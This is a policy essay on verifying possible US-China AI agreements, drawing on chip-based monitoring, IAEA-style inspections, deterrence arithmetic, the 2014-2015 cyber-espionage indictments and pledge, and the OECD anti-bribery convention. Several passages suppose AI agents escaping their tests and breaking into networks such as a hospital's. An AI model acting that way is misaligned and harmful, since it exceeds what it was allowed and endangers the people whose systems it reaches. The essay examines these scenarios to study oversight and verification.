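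The fingerprints can come from features inside the chips. Some chips already support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers can break the current versions. Beijing would also have to trust chips made by Nvidia, and Washington would have to trust chips made by Huawei. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

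Separate devices attached to the chips avoid part of this problem. They can be simpler than the chips they monitor, so the two sides could build them together in an older factory and take samples apart. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install some of these devices after only several months of focused work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. The method applies only to chips that inspectors know about.

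Human inspectors could begin sooner. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the nuclear agency's methods to see which might work for AI. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and interview staff without much new equipment, but they can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make it possible to check a few key data centres in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense work. Both are engineering estimates that assume governments want the system. Baker and colleagues, however, expect that states could get round the technical methods until there has been much more research and testing by people trying to defeat them.

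One proposal uses six layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one layer fails. Three are technical: features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each layer should cover both declared and undeclared sites, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 10% at hidden ones, a sensible cheat would use a hidden one, and the system would be only about 10% effective against it.

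### How much should a clean result reassure?

When an observer finds no violation, the other state may be complying, or the observer's method may be too poor to detect a violation. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the quality of the method matters.

Suppose Washington starts out 60% confident that Beijing is keeping an agreement. Each month it carries out a weak check, which raises an alarm 10% of the time if Beijing is cheating and 5% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a month with no alarm is therefore 95% if Beijing is complying and 90% if it is cheating. After one such month, Washington's confidence should rise only slightly, to (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90), or about 61%.

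| What Washington observes | Confidence that Beijing complies |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 |
| One weak check, no alarm | 0.61 |
| Twelve weak checks, no alarm | 0.74 |
| One strong check that catches 70% of cheating, no alarm | 0.83 |
| Twelve weak checks, at least one alarm | 0.49 |

One strong check is more reassuring than a year of weak ones, so a single agreed inspection may be worth more than twelve months of satellite pictures. Weak checks are still useful against a state that keeps cheating. If each has a 10% chance of detecting a violation, twelve independent checks have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of detecting it at least once. But if all twelve use the same satellite and the violation is underground, the checks are not independent and the last eleven add nothing.

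False alarms also accumulate. Even if Beijing is honest, the chance of at least one in twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so an alarm during the year lowers Washington's confidence only to 0.49. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would soon punish an innocent partner. Baker and colleagues instead suggest a series of steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause at the suspect data centre, and partial penalties.

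Verification can deter cheating without catching most of it. Suppose a state gains 10 units from cheating undetected and loses 30 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p*. This is negative when *p* exceeds 0.25, so even a system that misses 70% of violations would be enough. But if the gain were 90, as it might be for a decisive lead in AI, *p* would have to exceed 0.75. Deterrence also depends on whether the other side acts on what it finds. If it punishes only half of the violations it detects and lets the cheating state keep its gain in the rest, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

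In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that cheats on a deal can lose the deal's benefits if its secret programme succeeds, which everyone then notices, or if the other side detects the programme first. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period and spies have a 20% chance of detecting it when it hasn't, the cheat's chance of being discovered in that period is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%. That would be just enough to deter the cheat in the first example. But a state that secretly trains a powerful AI model can keep it secret afterwards, so its chance of being discovered is only the spies' 20%, which is too low to deter it.

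A state also has to detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development agreed between a leading country and a follower. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later reaches the frozen frontier faster and leaves the other less time to respond. In one version, where the two countries also carry out and verify matched safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but the general point seems sound. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold back any given ability indefinitely, and see it as a way to gain time to build defences.

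### Three promises, from the easiest to check to the hardest

The United States and China have discussed reporting AI incidents to each other and keeping humans in military decisions. They could also agree to limit AI training, which neither has offered to do. The ranking below mainly follows Harack and colleagues. They rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement as of 2025, and how well states might be able to verify them after five years of serious effort.

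| Promise | Checkable now? | After years of preparation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the training of large models | Hardly; outsiders see buildings, not computations | Yes, at data centres | Hidden sites, and a falling threshold |
| Report AI incidents | Only where the incident has a victim abroad | Perhaps | Showing what a government knew and when |
| Keep humans in military decisions | Hardly | To a limited extent | Secrecy, and the meaning of "control" |

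A *limit on training* is the first to consider because large training runs need many chips for a long time. How easily inspectors could enforce it depends on how high governments set it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand of them would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Satellite images would probably reveal a site of that size unless somebody had disguised it.

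Some proposals are much stricter, including one listed by Koopmanschap and Barten that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed that limit in about a month. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. A training limit is therefore easiest to check while only the largest data centres can exceed it.

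Today the order of the first two promises is arguably the reverse. States can partly check *incident reports* without new equipment, because victims can discover some incidents themselves. If Chinese investigators find an American agent in a hospital's network, Beijing can check whether and when Washington sent a notice. The two governments could also hold unannounced drills to see whether anyone answers the line.

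An incident that never leaves the country where it began has no foreign victims to report it. An agent that escapes from its test and spreads through its developer's own network may be a serious warning about similar models elsewhere, but a foreign government would have no way of knowing about it. To find such cases, inspectors would need equipment that detects dangerous activity inside data centres. Harack and colleagues think this may become possible but do not promise it, partly because states would worry about what else the equipment might transmit.

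Even when a notice is clearly missing, the other side has to work out why. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government will often learn of a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its silence could be a sign of complicity. That inference is reasonable only if companies have to tell their government about incidents, so a domestic reporting law would make the international promise easier to check and to keep.

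*Human control of military decisions* comes last. Even if an inspector found that a drone needed a person's approval to fire, its owner could install different software the next day. Harack and colleagues discuss several remedies, such as limiting the drone's computing hardware or checking which model it has loaded, but most depend on speculative technology or would reveal details that help an enemy defeat the weapon. They also consider having weapons record each decision and immediately send out a digital fingerprint of the record. The owner could show the record to a neutral examiner years later, when it was less sensitive, and the examiner could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered it.

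A record can show that an officer pressed a button four seconds after the software proposed a target, but it can't show whether he thought about it. If "human control" means that somebody exercised judgement, it is partly a claim about a state of mind, and Harack and colleagues say no method could verify such claims. A narrower rule, such as a minimum review time, would at least leave evidence.

A promise that nobody can check may still be worth making if breaking it brings little benefit. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and states accepted it partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches may be similar. Neither leader has an obvious reason to want a machine that could start a war without him, so the gain from cheating is probably small, and by the arithmetic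 above, even a small chance of detection should deter it. This reasoning is weaker for drones and air defence, where an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

### What a prosecutor can demand

An American prosecutor investigating an American developer has a much easier task than a foreign inspector. The prosecutor can use a grand jury to demand logs and testimony, ask a judge to authorise a search of the company's offices, and offer one employee immunity in return for testimony against another. Foreign inspectors have no such powers. They see only what the agreement allows, and the host state can send them home, although the agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Their one advantage is that they can visit on a fixed schedule or at random, without suspecting anyone of a crime.

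Domestic powers could also help a foreign government if it could confirm that the authorities were using them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Court records would provide some evidence. When the DOJ charges an AI company, Beijing can usually read the indictment and follow the trial, but it learns nothing about the cases that prosecutors decided not to bring, because grand jury proceedings are secret. Washington would probably learn less from Chinese courts, which close trials involving state secrets, and a case about a frontier model could easily involve them.

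## What happened when prosecution and international agreements were combined before?

In May 2014, the DOJ used an indictment to publicly accuse a rival state, charging five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Sixteen months later, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The United States had also prosecuted first and negotiated later in its campaign against foreign bribery, but twenty years separated the two steps.

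### The charges against Unit 61398

U.S. prosecutors charged five officers in Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army with 31 counts, including computer fraud, identity theft and economic espionage. They accused the officers of breaking into the computers of five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

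The United States spies on foreign governments but objected to spying that helped companies, so prosecutors described who stood to gain. In 2010, while the engineering firm Westinghouse was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, a Chinese military officer allegedly stole the plants' pipe designs. The allegation that most directly suggested a commercial purpose was that Unit 61398 had assigned another officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database about the steel industry.

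*US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reports that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. The officers stayed in China, which does not extradite its citizens, and none has stood trial. But in August 2014 the DOJ also charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, with helping to steal designs of military aircraft, and he pleaded guilty in an American court in 2016.

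### The promise of September 2015

In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. As Xi's state visit approached, news outlets reported that the administration was preparing to use them against China.

On 25 September the governments announced a commitment instead. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence. The commitment was much firmer than Trump's 2026 claim about "China's position" because each side had published what it promised.

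The sentence still left much open to dispute, because it allowed spying for national security and held a government responsible only for thefts it committed or knowingly supported. The White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) shows how Xi could use that last condition. Obama said Xi had told him he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, which Obama accepted. When a reporter asked Xi whether China would prosecute its hackers, he said China opposed such theft and would take American information seriously, but he did not promise any prosecutions. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the threat of sanctions.

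The leaders gave much of the follow-up to law enforcement officials. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side of a new ministerial dialogue, and Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, led the Chinese side. The Justice Department, which had charged the officers, now helped to run the agreement with their government.

At their first meeting, in December 2015, the U.S. and Chinese ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Officials practised on invented cases the following April. The two countries' leaders had also agreed on a hotline, but the two sides settled its procedures only in June 2016, almost nine months later, according to the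 department's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). The hotline was running by December, according to the *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), which also mentions a status report that the two sides used to judge how well they cooperated on cases.

Guo said the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to CRIEnglish's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). Outsiders could not check this because the published summaries list meetings and procedures, but not how many requests either side answered or how many hackers were arrested.

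### Why did the intrusions fall?

The best public figures came from FireEye, an American security company. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were on the networks of American organisations.

FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. A long intrusion probably appears in several monthly counts, so some of the fall could mean that hackers stayed for less time or that victims removed them sooner. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90% fall over two years and says that China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge.

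FireEye was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Thirteen groups also kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. One was still collecting data on navigation software at an American technology company in March 2016.

Several explanations fit at least part of this record.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
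|---|---|---|
| The indictments of 2014 | The fall began soon after the first one | The officers were safe in China, and military reform had already started |
| The threat of sanctions in 2015 | Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit | It came too late to start the fall |
| The agreement of September 2015 | Intrusions were still low eight months later | It came too late to start the fall, and 13 groups carried on |
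| Reform of the Chinese military | Xi was centralising cyber units and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves | The main reorganisation came only in December 2015 |
| Better concealment | At least one group replaced tools that a public report had exposed | FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods |

The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it, although it may have kept the numbers down afterwards. It is harder to tell how much the indictments and the military reforms each contributed. Their effects may even have combined, since the DOJ had just publicly described an army unit doing programming for a state-owned company, which was arguably the kind of side work Xi wanted to stop.

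American pressure should have reduced intrusions mainly in the United States, whereas military reform should have reduced them everywhere. A breakdown by country would have helped distinguish these explanations, but FireEye reported a combined decline for the United States and 25 other countries, which fits both. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, cited several causes, including the sanctions threat, and said that "they all contributed to a positive result", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. He may well be right, but a government can't determine from his answer which of these measures to use again.

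FireEye was least able to test the explanation of concealment. It could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly among its own customers, so a hacker who had learned to evade detection would have looked like one who had stopped.

### Had China broken its promise?

At the opening of a successor dialogue in October 2017, Trump's officials and their Chinese counterparts said that the agreements reached in the earlier dialogue since 2015 "remain[ed] valid", according to Federal Times' *Trump admin, China reaffirm commitment to 2015 cyber agreement* (2017). The Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) traces the successor dialogue to Trump's first meeting with Xi.

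By November 2018 the American view had changed. When asked whether China was violating the agreement, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said, "We think they are." He also told Reuters that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Both statements can be true, because a single theft for a company's benefit would break the agreement, no matter how many others had stopped.

In December the DOJ charged two more Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. According to its announcement, *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they belonged to a hacking group called APT10 and had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. The defendants charged in 2014 were soldiers, so some of the hacking may have moved from the army to the intelligence service. That can't be the full explanation, because prosecutors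 dated APT10's campaigns back to 2006.

APT10 allegedly broke into firms that manage computer systems for other companies, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. One such break-in can expose many businesses, so FireEye's count of break-ins could have fallen by much more than the amount of stolen information.

Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged activity violated China's commitment. As evidence of a commercial motive, he pointed out that many victims worked in industries that Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan targeted for growth. This overlap suggests a commercial motive, but armies are interested in several of the same industries. FireEye had already conceded that when stolen data could serve either purpose, it could not be sure of the motive without seeing how the thieves used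 the data. SecurityWeek reports that Britain and other allies also linked APT10 to the ministry, which makes the attribution more credible but does not establish the motive.

China denied the charges and could still claim to have kept the agreement. It could blame private hackers or, if the evidence of state involvement became too strong, say that the spying served national security. The United States could claim compliance just as easily, since Obama had said that his government did not spy for commercial gain and Beijing had no way to check. After Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, Chinese state media treated American complaints as hypocrisy.

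Much of the best evidence was in classified files and in the records of security companies' customers. A court could have tested some of it at trial, but the defendants were in China. Rosenstein called exposing such conduct through the criminal justice system "a valuable tool", and other governments and companies can learn what to look for from a detailed indictment. But an indictment is only the prosecution's account, and Rosenstein noted that the defendants were presumed innocent.

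The Council on Foreign Relations considers the possibility that Beijing never meant to give up commercial spying and only wanted "to stop getting caught". If so, Obama could not have used the number of detected intrusions to judge whether Beijing had kept its word.

### How other countries came to outlaw foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which makes it a crime to offer a foreign official anything of value in order to win or keep business. The Act covers American companies and citizens, foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges, and anyone who carries out part of the bribery in the United States. The DOJ brings the criminal cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission brings civil ones against listed companies.

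American exporters complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes. German companies, for example, could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. American politicians now raise the same worry about one-sided restraint in AI. Congress kept the ban on foreign bribery and in 1988 asked the president to negotiate similar rules with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

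Governments combined prosecution with an international agreement in the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which they signed in 1997 and which 46 countries have joined. Each country must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials and must punish companies as well as individuals. The convention makes foreign bribery an extraditable offence among its members and requires them to help one another with evidence. Article 5 forbids prosecutors from letting national economic interest, relations with another state, or the identity of the suspect influence their decisions.

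Because the members outlaw the same act, their prosecutors can divide a large case. In January 2020 the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay France, Britain and the United States about €3.6 billion to settle their coordinated bribery investigations. Since all three countries had similar laws, no court had to decide whether one country was imposing its law on another's company.

### How the members review each other

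The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which every party to the convention has a seat, checks whether members keep their promises. The early reviews asked whether a country had passed the right law; later ones concentrated on whether it used the law. A review runs roughly like this:

1. Two other members supply the examiners, and the country under review answers a long questionnaire about its laws and cases.
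2. The examiners visit. They question police, prosecutors and judges, but also companies, lawyers, journalists and campaigners, who may tell them things that officials leave out.
3. The whole group discusses the draft report. The country can argue with the findings but cannot veto them.
4. The OECD publishes the report with recommendations, and about two years later the country has to explain what it has done about them.

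If a country does little, the group can send a senior delegation or issue a public warning. It can't fine anyone, and its warnings have less financial effect than the money-laundering grey list, which banks act on.

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Ministers cited national security, and Britain's highest court ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. The working group criticised Britain publicly and sent examiners back. This pressure helped bring about a much stricter Bribery Act in 2010, but the Saudi investigation never resumed in Britain. The DOJ had opened its own investigation, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included making false statements, and paid $400 million.

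Enforcement has still been very uneven. The OECD's 2020 review of the United States counted 115 individuals and 174 companies that American authorities had convicted or otherwise sanctioned in just under nine years. Its 2019 review of Japan counted 12 individuals and two companies in twenty years. Mexico had prosecuted no cases in the 19 years before its 2018 review. A country with honest exporters would also have few cases, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the United States and Japan.

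Transparency International, a campaign group that grades exporting countries, counted seven active enforcers in 2018, four in 2020 and two in 2022, the United States and Switzerland. After two decades of peer review, the system still relied heavily on the United States, which had started it.

The convention also has a large gap in its membership because China has not joined. China has had its own law against bribing foreign officials since 2011, but because it is outside the convention, its use of that law is not reviewed by the members. According to both governments' lists from the September 2015 summit, China agreed to consider joining the working group as a participant.

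### When the main enforcer stopped

On 10 February 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to open no new FCPA investigations for 180 days, unless she made an exception, and to review the existing ones. He argued that overzealous enforcement harmed American companies by punishing practices common among their foreign competitors. This looks very much like the national economic interest that prosecutors must ignore under Article 5.

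Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, ended the pause in June with new guidelines that give weight to links with drug cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, and threats to national security. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should leave routine business practices alone and need a senior official's approval to open a case. They also shouldn't choose targets by nationality, but weighing harm to American companies will tend to lead them to foreign ones.

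The working group can question American officials at its regular meetings and criticise the United States in a review, but it can't order the DOJ to reopen a case. In 2025 it apparently made no public finding that the United States had broken the convention. American officials could say that the law was still in force and that serious cases would continue, much as China could say in 2018 that it still opposed commercial hacking. The American case differed because Trump's order and Blanche's guidelines were public, so people argued about what they meant rather than whether they existed.

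Other members of the convention could keep prosecuting bribery without the United States. In March 2025, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a task force on international bribery. A company that no longer feared the DOJ could still face charges in London or Paris, or in the United States under a later president if the deadline for charges had not passed. A convention can preserve some enforcement when its strongest member pulls back, provided that other members have the laws, staff and will to take over.

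### What transfers to AI, and what does not

The bribery convention worked best where its members had outlawed the same act. For AI, shared offences would cover only part of the problem. The United States and China both prohibit breaking into computers, but neither makes it a specific crime to release a model with dangerous abilities. Governments that wanted to copy the convention would first have to agree on an offence, such as hiding a serious AI incident from the authorities. Concealment may be easier to define than "unsafe release" because it does not require an agreed safety test.

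An AI agreement modelled on the anti-bribery convention would also leave each state to prosecute its own developers, as the convention mostly expects states to do with their own exporters. When the DOJ charged the Chinese hackers, it was prosecuting another state's nationals, which is why the evidence never reached a trial. Domestic courts could see the evidence, but foreign reviewers would need enough access to judge whether those courts and prosecutors were doing their jobs. In bribery cases, reviewers can read judgments and settlements and talk to defence lawyers, but a government could keep much of a frontier AI case secret.

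Break-ins by AI agents could be easier to attribute than those by the hackers. Spies try to hide who they are, whereas a developer whose agents escape from a test can usually identify them from its records, provided it keeps the records and hands them over. A stranger running a published model is much harder to trace. Even a correct attribution may not show that a state broke its word. Xi's remark about 1.3 billion people would be a stronger defence for AI, because a government could say it had not known about the agents and their developer had not intended the break-in. A promise modelled on "knowingly support" would excuse both. A promise to investigate every reported break-in and answer within a fixed number of days would be harder to evade.

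Overseeing AI would be easier than these earlier efforts in one respect, because there are fewer actors to monitor. FireEye had to follow 72 groups, and the OECD's reviewers have to judge how governments police many thousands of exporters. At most a few dozen companies train models near the frontier, so reviewers could ask what a government had done about each one. This advantage shrinks once developers publish the weights of their most capable models.

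Both precedents worked slowly, which counts against relying on them for AI. The 2014 indictment covered conduct going back to 2006, and a round of OECD reviews takes years. Such delays are tolerable for bribery and trade-secret theft, which do their damage gradually and give prosecutors many chances to catch a repeat offender. But an AI agent could cripple a hospital in an afternoon, long before any prosecution or peer review began.
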